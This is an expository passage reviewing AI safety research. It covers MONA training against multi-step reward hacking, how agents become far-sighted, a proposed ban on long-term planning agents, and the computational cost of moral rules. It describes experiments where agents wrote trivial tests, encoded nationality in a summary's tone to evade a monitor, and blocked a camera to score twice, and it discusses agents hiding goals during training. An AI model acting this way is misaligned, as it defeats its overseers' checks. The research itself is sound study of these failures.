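The most developed proposal is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), from Google DeepMind. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the way ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for every reward that follows it:

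credit for step t = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Under MONA, the later rewards disappear from the formula and an overseer's judgment takes their place:

credit for step t = rₜ + aₜ

Here aₜ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

Suppose the hospital asks its buyer to write a quality test for gloves and then buy gloves that pass. The overseer scores a strict test 0.7 and a lax one 0.5. Gloves that pass the strict test are expensive, so buying them earns a reward of 0.6, while the lax test allows cheap gloves that earn 1.0. Without discounting, ordinary training adds this later reward to the overseer's score, for a total of 1.5 for the lax test and 1.3 for the strict one, so the buyer learns to write lax tests. MONA uses only the overseer's score for the test, so the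 buyer learns to write strict ones. This works even if the overseer doesn't realize that a lax test is a way of cheating, as long as the overseer scores it slightly lower.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing a step has no incentive to influence the states and rewards of later steps. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for the current step, for example by describing a bad test persuasively. MONA therefore does not protect against harm that takes a single step, such as signing a disastrous ten-year contract.

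### Three tests and a follow-up

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments built to reward an unwanted multi-step strategy. In one, the agent was a Google language model that wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another language model graded the tests for correctness but not coverage. Ordinary training led the agent to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, so that very poor code could pass.

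In the second environment, the agent summarized a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone, while a monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The designers built the data so that an applicant's finances indicated the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

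Ordinary training produced an agent that beat 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances doubtfully. The monitor apparently didn't cause the agent to hide nationality, because the agent also hid it in a run where the researchers had accidentally rewarded mentioning it. Earlier safety training had perhaps taught the model not to bring it up.

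In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the round when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the published data.

| Environment | Ordinary training | MONA | What MONA gave up |
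|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Learned to write trivial tests | Did not | Scored lower on its own tests, but higher on tests it had never seen |
| Loans | Learned to hide nationality and averaged more than 0.4 | Did not, and averaged about 0.4 | The extra reward available only by using nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Blocked the camera in 91.5% of rounds and did the task as intended in 7.7% | 0.0% and 99.9% | The reward for a second box |

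In all three environments, MONA earned less reward only by the faulty measure and did better at what the designers wanted. But the researchers had chosen environments where the measure was faulty. The camera figures also need careful reading, because one of the three ordinary training runs in that experiment never learned to block the camera. A further run started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. This is stronger evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives.

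The programming result depended on the grader. In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, pointed out that a grader that scored tests only on correctness would rate a trivial test as highly as a thorough one, so MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either. Lindner replied that the grader probably gave thorough tests higher scores without being told to, and that human overseers would too.

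The camera experiment used perfect approval, calculated from an agent that already did the task properly. In the 2026 follow-up, Heath replaced it with two simple models trained on examples, one to predict intended behavior and one to predict cheating. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe. Most of the results also come from single runs.

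### What a cautious overseer would miss

MONA loses the most performance when no overseer would recognize the best strategy as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, a move that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks a panel of experts might have approved Move 37, because commentators took it seriously once they saw it. Experts would find it harder to approve some openings that AI programs discovered, because those openings make sense to people only after about ten more moves.

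In theory, an agent that optimizes perfectly under MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each step equals the value the expert could achieve by taking over from there. Lindner expects the agent to do much better, because people can recognize good ideas they would never have had. Filan suggested testing this directly by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

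Designers can reduce this drawback by making each step longer. They might let a research agent work for an hour and then judge its approach, instead of judging its results after a day. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or begin a plan that people couldn't reverse. A day of glove orders might qualify. The safe length depends on how complicated the harmful strategy is, which designers usually won't know. In a version of Camera Dropbox where blocking the camera took more boxes, agents started cheating only when they looked further ahead.

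Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' misbehavior. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks.

### The overseer can't compute the future either

MONA moves forecasting from the agent's training to the overseer, who faces the same intractable problem. If nobody at the hospital realizes that a cheap saline contract may help drive a manufacturer out of the market, the overseer will approve the contract and the buyer will learn to sign others like it. Even if the buyer foresaw the resulting shortage, its training would give it no reason to act on that knowledge.

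The hospital still gains something, because training no longer searches for long strategies that exploit the hospital's mistakes. Ordinary training can reinforce any sequence of steps that scores well, even if nobody understands why. Under MONA, training reinforces a harmful first step only if it looks good to the overseer when the agent takes it. A long unsupervised sequence can also lead to situations that people don't understand, where they have to rely on the score.

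It also helps that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. An overseer who can't tell whether a contract will contribute to a shortage can still notice that it is unusually hard to cancel, and reject it for that reason alone.

Giving the overseer better forecasts to make up for poor foresight can undo the protection. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each task, and the reward it earned served as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to the tone. A prediction market could have the same effect if traders noticed the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. The approval would then reward the trick without the overseer learning of it.

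Filan argues that an overseer is dangerous when they foresee a good result but not the bad way in which the agent will bring it about. An overseer who foresees neither gives the first step no special credit, and one who foresees both will object. Lindner agrees that this could happen with a prediction market but thinks it unlikely with people who imagine the steps themselves.

The hospital could easily run into this problem. A forecasting program might predict that a new supplier will cut costs by 20 percent without showing that the savings come from skipping safety tests. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan makes sense to the overseer, and as little as possible on real or simulated outcomes. An overseer will be more tempted to rely on a forecast nobody can explain when the future is harder to predict.

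### From short-sighted training to far-sighted agents

An agent can still develop long-term strategies after the incentive for them is removed, for example through selection over longer periods. Suppose a hospital group trains 100 AI buyers, scores each one daily, and every three months replaces the worst 20 with copies of the best 20. Each score rewards only that day's results, but the replacements favor buyers whose early orders improved their results later in the three months.

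Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this effect with population-based training, which works in much the same way. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward in the current round and raises it in the next. An agent with a discount factor of zero should always defect.

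Simple learning algorithms defected, but agents under population-based training often learned to cooperate with their future selves. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes produced cooperation even without selection among agents. In a second test, agents predicted two random numbers. The best prediction for each was zero, but deliberately mispredicting one number made the other easier to predict later. Population-based training again favored agents that accepted a worse prediction now to make a better one later.

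Krueger and colleagues prevented this in both tests by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so no learner stayed in a copy to benefit from what it had set up there. This method did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests shift faster and further. Developers who try several versions of an agent and keep the one with the best annual results also select for long-term success, though much more weakly.

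Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that if people approve steps by imagining where they lead, training will reward an agent for planning futures that look good to them. In his example, an AI writes the opening of a book that will turn into propaganda for AI, and the reader approves because the finished book seems likely to sell. Lindner accepts that such a strategy could earn the highest approval but thinks training is unlikely to find it, since the first small moves toward it would bring no extra approval. Filan replied with a hypothetical AI chemist whose products each make the overseer slightly more approving. Lindner had no reason to think MONA would prevent this.

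An agent may also learn a goal that extends beyond its training episodes. If a hospital's purchasing agent is trained only on episodes that end with the month, the goals "save the hospital money" and "save the hospital money until midnight on the 31st" earn the same score, but the first is simpler. A language model might also imitate a far-sighted person, such as an executive with a ten-year plan.

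An agent with a short horizon can also end up acting as if it cared about the future because of how it reasons about itself. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes away 10 in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the present should press it. But if the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does, then pressing means its predecessor probably pressed too, which would leave it with 1 − 10 = −9 points. Refraining would leave it with 0, so it does better to refrain.

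In another version, the 10-point penalty falls on every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on should refrain if it thinks the chance that it is past step 1,000 is more than 10 percent. An agent unsure whether it is still in training might hide its real goals for a similar reason, even though it cares only about the present.

These last cases are thought experiments, and myopic training would tend to discourage such reasoning, because each refusal to press earns the agent one point less. Krueger and colleagues' tests are stronger evidence, though only from very simple agents. They show that a developer can't make an agent short-sighted just by setting its discount factor to zero.

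### A ban on capable long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that the law should bar developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They argue that an agent built to maximize its reward over a long period has a strong incentive to stop people from ever withholding that reward. If it can plan far better than people, it may succeed.

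They think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. Michael Cohen said on the Center for AI Policy's podcast that a test giving the agent a real chance to escape would be too dangerous to run, and that a fake chance would work only until an agent recognized it and behaved well to pass. He would relax the ban once scientists could verify that such agents were safe.

The argument doesn't require optimal planning. In almost any future, an agent benefits from protecting its reward from interference, so it might not need the large advantage in long-range strategy that Barak and Edelman doubted AI would ever have.

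The proposal is harder to defend as a workable law. It defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to prefer plans that it expects to serve a goal better over a long time. That definition includes a hospital's AI purchasing agent trained on its year-end savings, so the law's scope depends almost entirely on where regulators set the capability threshold. Cohen accepts that regulators would have to use indirect measures and would sometimes ban harmless systems. Cohen and colleagues also call for mandatory reporting and controls on production. *Position* (2025) instead proposes basing regulation on the sequences of actions an agent carries out autonomously, which may be easier to observe than its purpose.

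Competition is a more serious obstacle. In a report on whether AI systems will fake good behavior during training, Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build agents for goals such as making a company as profitable as possible within a year. Even safety training gives developers a reason to lengthen horizons. They want a chatbot to refuse to help with a bomb that won't go off for ten years, and an agent that cared only about the present conversation would have no reason of its own to refuse.

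A strict limit on an agent's planning horizon might make it less useful. Cohen's own proposed alternative is an agent that works with one person inside a sealed room and cares only about the reward it receives before the door opens. He told Kraus that engineers could build it, but that its isolation would be inconvenient for some uses. A company would have little reason to choose it if its rivals' agents dealt directly with customers.

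How much business a short-horizon agent would lose depends on the task. Training on the final result can produce strategies that an overseer would have missed, but it works best where outcomes can be measured quickly and reliably. The commercial pressure to use long-horizon agents may therefore be weakest for decisions whose outcomes are slow or hard to measure, such as choosing a saline supplier, though a company might still adopt one because it expected an advantage.

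### Short horizons for safety research

Carlsmith argues that much of the research needed to make AI safe doesn't require agents with long-term goals. An agent can find bugs, run short experiments, attack a system to expose its weaknesses or write a paper, and people can judge each piece of work soon after it is finished.

Short-horizon agents might help with long projects that people couldn't plan themselves. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year but has no idea how. An AI that cares only about its immediate reward proposes the next step, and the person rewards it if they judge the step to be good. If the person can reliably recognize good steps, the AI's best strategy is to propose steps that lead to the billion dollars. If the person can be fooled, the likely result is a plan that looks good but fails, which is much less dangerous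 than a plan to take control.

Carlsmith gives four reasons why this approach might not be enough. Some essential work may be too hard for people to judge. Developers may be unable to give an agent only short-term goals, given the ways agents can become far-sighted. A capable short-term agent may also be easy to turn into a long-term one, since a user could keep asking it for the best next step toward a distant goal and carry out every answer automatically. Finally, agents trained directly on long-term results may outcompete agents built this way.

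The last reason is weaker for safety research than for commercial products, because a company can do safety research more slowly without losing customers. But delay still matters if other companies are quickly building more dangerous systems. Carlsmith also thinks people may well train agents with long-term goals even if safety research doesn't need them.

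## Are rules easier to follow than consequences are to calculate?

Designers can give an agent rules instead of shortening its planning horizon. A common argument for rules is that following one takes less work than predicting consequences. A hospital's buying agent can instantly check whether a supplier is on the approved list, but it can't calculate how an order will affect the drug supply in four years. But some rules, such as "do no harm", can be nearly as hard to follow as consequences are to calculate.

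### How a rule shortens a search

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat a moral decision as a search through possible sequences of actions. The agent chooses how much of the world to represent (the people or groups it tells apart and the relationships between them) and how many steps ahead to look. The cost of working out the consequences is then roughly

cost ≈ H · b · C

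where H is the number of steps, b is the number of people, groups and relationships, and C is the number of plans the agent has to compare. Simulating one plan is cheap. Most of the trouble comes from C, which can grow exponentially with H.

A prohibition reduces C because the agent can discard a forbidden plan without simulating it. Suppose the hospital's buyer has ten possible actions a day and plans six days ahead, which gives a million plans. If rules forbid four of the ten actions every day, only 46,656 plans remain. Forbidding a single action on only the first day removes 100,000 of the million plans, because a tenth of them start with that action.

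Over 12 days, the same four prohibitions cut the number of plans by a factor of 459, but 2.2 billion remain. The prohibitions reduce the choices per day from 10 to 6, but the number of plans still grows exponentially with the number of days. Only a rule that specifies a single action for every situation removes the need to search.

Kanwal and colleagues also derive a trade-off between breadth and foresight. In the simplest version, if an agent with a fixed computing budget doubles b, it must halve the number of steps it looks ahead. This version leaves out C to keep the mathematics manageable, so it can't be used to estimate how much computation a rule saves. The formula for the computation required is partly a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it.

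Saving work this way can also remove the best option. In the paper's example, a website wants to reduce polarization among five users: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two pairs. The best choice is to sanction only the extremists. A planner that looks two steps ahead also sanctions the connector, because the resentment spreads after those two steps. A planner that looks further ahead avoids this mistake, unless it has put the extremists and the connector in one category and must treat them alike. In that case, it can't choose the best option however far ahead it looks. A rule such as "suspend everyone who passes on extremist posts" would have the same weakness.

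### When nothing is permitted

A rule has to hold at every step, so a longer plan has more chances to break one. Suppose a hospital has 12 days' stock of saline. Its buyer must never let the stock fall below ten days' use, and it may buy only from approved suppliers, none of which can deliver this week. If the buyer plans one day ahead, it sees no problem, but if it plans three days ahead, every plan it can find breaks a rule, either by letting the stock fall to nine days' use or by buying from an unapproved supplier.

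When the rules conflict, they don't settle which should give way. The hospital could rank them in advance, but a sensible ranking requires someone to consider which violation would do more damage. That is the forecasting the rules were meant to avoid, although people can do it once, before the emergency, and the agent can reuse the answer.

### When a rule needs a forecast

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, points out that following a simple rule depends on several assumptions. An agent can follow "In situation X, do Y" in a single step if it has stored an answer for every situation. For a storeroom of 1,000 items, each in stock or out, it would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ stored answers. The agent also has to recognize X correctly, and Y has to be the right response every time X occurs.

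How hard it is to follow "do not harm others" depends on what the agent can do. A car at high speed mostly has to avoid hitting anyone, but nobody could list all the ways a robot in a classroom could cause harm. The hospital's buyer could harm patients elsewhere by signing a cheap saline contract, and it can't tell whether a particular contract would without predicting the market. Stenseke notes that the best way for a machine to obey the rule might be to do nothing, which wouldn't help the hospital's own patients.

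The Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", is another example. An agent that consults only its own preferences has to compare each possible action with each preference. To consult everyone's preferences, it has to repeat this for every person. With two actions, 8 billion people and five preferences each, that makes 80 billion comparisons, which a computer making a billion a second would finish in 80 seconds. The real obstacle is that nobody knows what 8 billion people prefer, which is close to Hayek's objection to central planning.

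### Checking a finished plan

Even when an agent knows exactly what its actions will do, some moral principles are much harder to check than others. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel studied this case in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. In their model, the designer gives every action and every possible fact a moral value, and a program has to decide whether a principle permits a given plan.

| Principle | It permits a plan if | Difficulty of checking |
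|---|---|---|
| Deontology (ethics based on duties) | No action in the plan is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Skipping parts of the plan would not have prevented any of the final harm | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | None of the final harm is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The actions are acceptable, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to it, and the good outweighs the bad | co-NP-complete |
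| Utilitarianism | No other reachable result is better | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law of robotics | No other plan would have prevented any of the final harm | PSPACE-complete |

A problem is in the class co-NP if a program can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". For example, a critic can show that a plan breaks the do-no-harm principle by naming the actions the agent should have skipped. But finding those actions may require trying every combination, and no fast method works in general unless P = NP.

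Suppose a buyer places two orders, either of which would empty a regional warehouse and leave a clinic without saline. Skipping one order doesn't prevent the harm, because the other still empties the warehouse, so the buyer must skip both. A plan with 30 orders has about a billion combinations of orders to skip. Lindner and colleagues prove that the problem is hard by translating 3-SAT into it. Choosing which actions to skip corresponds to setting each 3-SAT variable to true or false, and the harm disappears only if those values satisfy every clause.

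The check for deontology is fast only because the designer has already labelled every action. "Sign the contract" gets the same label whether or not the contract helps drive a manufacturer out of business. The check also assumes that a plan already exists. In planning problems of this type, just determining whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete. Removing the forbidden actions leaves another problem of the same type, so a buyer that obeys every rule may find it as hard as before to plan how to keep the wards supplied.

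Strict rules against harm can also forbid every available choice. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Asimov's law forbids a robot to cause harm or to allow harm it could have prevented. Diverting the trolley causes one death and doing nothing allows five, so the law permits neither. The ordinary do-no-harm principle avoids this problem because it always permits doing nothing.

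### Duties, consequences and virtues

Stenseke surveys complexity results for consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and finds intractable problems in all three. Consequentialism is computationally hard because it involves planning with hidden states and choosing the best combination of actions when the actions affect one another.

Deontology becomes hard if the agent has to justify its rules as well as obey them. An agent might justify its rules by showing that everybody would be better off if everybody followed them. Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium if nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total benefit is NP-hard, and so is getting close to it. It can be much easier to find an equilibrium that isn't the best, particularly when people can coordinate on a shared signal such as a traffic light. A rule that everyone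 has good reason to follow may therefore be much worse than one that nobody has found.

Reasoning about obligations in formal logic also takes computation. One system with a very limited vocabulary is tractable, but a richer one that describes what agents bring about by their choices is undecidable.

Virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do. Stenseke treats character, for this purpose, as something an agent learns from experience. A learned habit takes little time to apply, but learning it takes examples. A standard result in learning theory says that

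n = (1/ε) · ln(N/δ)

examples are enough, where N is the number of patterns the agent considers, ε is the error rate it will accept and δ is the chance of ending up with a worse one. Suppose each purchasing decision has 20 yes-or-no features, and the hospital wants at most 1 percent errors with 95 percent confidence. If the agent considers only rules that list which features must be present, about 1,700 examples are enough. If it considers every possible pattern, the formula asks for about 73 million. The formula assumes that the right pattern is among those considered and that future cases resemble the examples. Even with enough examples, finding a pattern that fits them can be intractable.

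Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is true of a machine that would always find the best answer quickly, but most of the results, like the theorems about planning, concern only the worst case. Stenseke also concludes, more importantly here, that deontology is in many cases no simpler computationally than its alternatives, because the difficulty depends on which rules an agent follows and how much of the work someone has done beforehand.

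Limited computation can occasionally make agents behave better. Suppose the hospital and a supplier know that they will trade exactly 100 times. Either could cheat on the last trade without fear of retaliation. Since both know this, neither has a reason to be honest on the 99th, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trade. In 1985 the game theorist Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation can be stable if both sides have too little memory to count to the last round. An agent that follows the rule "always deal honestly" also cooperates without calculation, although a dishonest partner can exploit it.

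### Mixing rules with calculation

Many proposals for ethical machines combine rules with some attention to consequences. According to Stenseke, the rules in these hybrids may block actions that designers consider always wrong, save time in familiar cases, or provide a default when the agent has no other basis for choosing.

When a rule saves time, it is usually because somebody did the work earlier, by reasoning, learning or collecting moral knowledge. An agent that never reconsiders a rule never discovers that something else would have been better. Stenseke calls the belief that inherited rules must have good reasons behind them "optimistic conservatism". A hybrid agent can reduce this risk by sometimes stopping to think, but it then faces the familiar problem of deciding when to think and for how long.

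In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) propose giving rules more or less weight depending on the circumstances. They imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. In the little time it has, the robot predicts that the blockade will last and calculates that saving the insulin will save more lives. A longer analysis would have shown that the blockade would probably end soon. A rule to help anyone in immediate danger would have sent the robot to the patient without needing a forecast.

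Szabo and Modgil argue from cases like this that rules deserve more weight when computing time is short or consequences are uncertain. They think rules deserve less weight in situations the rule-makers didn't foresee, such as when a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance. This is sensible, but the two recommendations conflict when an emergency is both rushed and unfamiliar, as emergencies often are. The robot example also depends on the forecast being wrong. If the blockade had continued, following the rule might have led to dozens of deaths.

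Another kind of hybrid maximizes an objective within limits set by rules. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) presents such a method for agents that learn from rewards. The rule can include a probability, such as requiring a robot to act so that it has at least a 50 percent chance of reaching its goal while avoiding a pit. The agent has to estimate that probability to follow the rule, so it still has to forecast.

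Such a rule can also make a good policy harder to find. A limit on total risk makes choices depend on one another when an agent with a full view of the state could otherwise make them separately. If the hospital accepts a 1 percent chance of running out of saline this month, its buyer can take more risk on one order only by being more careful with the others. Makarova and Abbas guarantee only a local optimum, a policy that nearby alternatives can't improve on, and a very different policy might be much better.

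### Rules in a simulated rescue

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compared agents with and without rules in a simulated search and rescue. A vehicle moves around a 20-by-20 grid that contains five victims, a safe haven and five 4-by-4 hazard zones. The user tells the agent which victim to rescue. Each victim can wait 45 time units, and the vehicle can carry two people at once. A rule forbids entering the hazard zones.

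The researchers ran five agents through the same 1,000 random scenarios:

- The amoral agent goes straight for the assigned victim and ignores the rule.
- The deontic agent does the same job but avoids the hazard zones.
- The utilitarian agent ignores the rule and picks up other victims on the way if its score improves.
- The combined agent also picks up other victims, but obeys the rule.
- The dutiful agent is like the combined agent but makes a detour only if it can still save the assigned victim.

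Normally a move takes one time unit, or six if it enters a hazard cell. In a second version of the experiment, entering a hazard cell takes no extra time.

| Agent | Rescued the assigned victim, hazards slow | Rescued the assigned victim, hazards not slow |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Combined | Low | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

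In the first version, the deontic agent, which followed the rule, did better at the assigned task than the amoral agent, which pursued only that task. This was because of the time penalty in hazard zones. Driving through a zone takes 24 time units, more than half the time a victim has, while going around usually adds only a few moves. The amoral agent's route planning ignored this delay, so the rule made up for a planning fault. Without the penalty, the amoral agent succeeded every time, and the rule lowered the deontic agent's success rate by nearly 19 percentage points. Many of those failures may have involved victims inside the zones, which covered up to a fifth of the grid.

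The utilitarian agent was also a poor planner. It gained 50 points for picking up an extra victim and lost 100 for each death, but it compared its score only up to the moment of the pickup, so it left out the loss if the detour caused the assigned victim to die later. Its poor results are therefore evidence against shortsighted calculation, but they don't show how a utilitarian agent with more foresight would have done.

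The combined agent obeyed the hazard rule but still abandoned assigned victims to help others. The dutiful agent solved this problem and also rescued more people overall. Without the time penalty, it saved an average of 1.54 victims per scenario, compared with 1.36 for the combined agent. The dutiful agent had the best balance of results, but its extra rule, unlike the hazard rule, required it to look further ahead. Before each detour, it had to forecast whether it could still reach the assigned victim in time.

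A grid like this can show how several ways of deciding interact, and the second version was a good test of why the rule helped. But changing one number in the simulation reversed the main comparison, so the results don't show that rules generally improve performance. The rule was also unusually easy to follow, because the agent could always tell which cells were hazardous and no other rule required it to enter them. A hospital's buyer, by contrast, doesn't know in advance which contracts will lead to shortages.

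### Rules or judgment

AI companies have to decide how far to rely on rules in models that millions of people use. Anthropic relies mostly on its models' judgment instead. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith compare the two approaches. Clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. But they can't cover every situation, and they can do harm when a model applies them rigidly where they don't serve their purpose.

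The constitution has only a few absolute prohibitions, such as never giving significant help with a biological weapons attack, and tries to explain the reasons for its rules. One argument for this approach is that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might learn a more general habit of protecting itself at the expense of the people it talks to.

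Askell and Carlsmith think firm rules make most sense when mistakes are very costly, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. They don't list a shortage of computing time. Unreliable judgment could include bad forecasts, but the section on human oversight is more specific. Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", because imperfect training may have given it harmful values or mistaken views. Better ways of checking a model's values might remove this reason, but more computing power wouldn't.

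A developer could instead put more weight on obedience, for example by requiring a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. This requirement would matter most when the model has found a workaround that would succeed, so the difficulty of finding good plans couldn't be the only reason for it. It would make more sense as a way to keep people in charge of a model whose judgment they can't yet verify.

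Following rules also requires some prediction. To obey a ban on helping with biological weapons, a model has to judge whether an answer would give significant help, which depends on what the person already knows and might do next. Because the ban is fixed in advance, the model does not have to weigh the benefits of an exception, but it still has to recognize which cases the ban covers.

### Written rules and followed rules

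A developer can write a rule that is easy to check and still produce a model that breaks it. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution.

Even rare violations could matter to a hospital. If an agent broke a rule in one order out of 1,000, a hospital that placed 10,000 orders a year could expect about ten violations.

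The hospital doesn't have to rely on the agent to obey every rule. Its ordering system could enforce limits on suppliers and spending, even if the agent has concluded that an exception is justified. This works for rules that a program can check from the order itself, much as Lindner and colleagues found labelled actions easy to check. A filter for "do no harm" would have to make the same forecasts as the agent.
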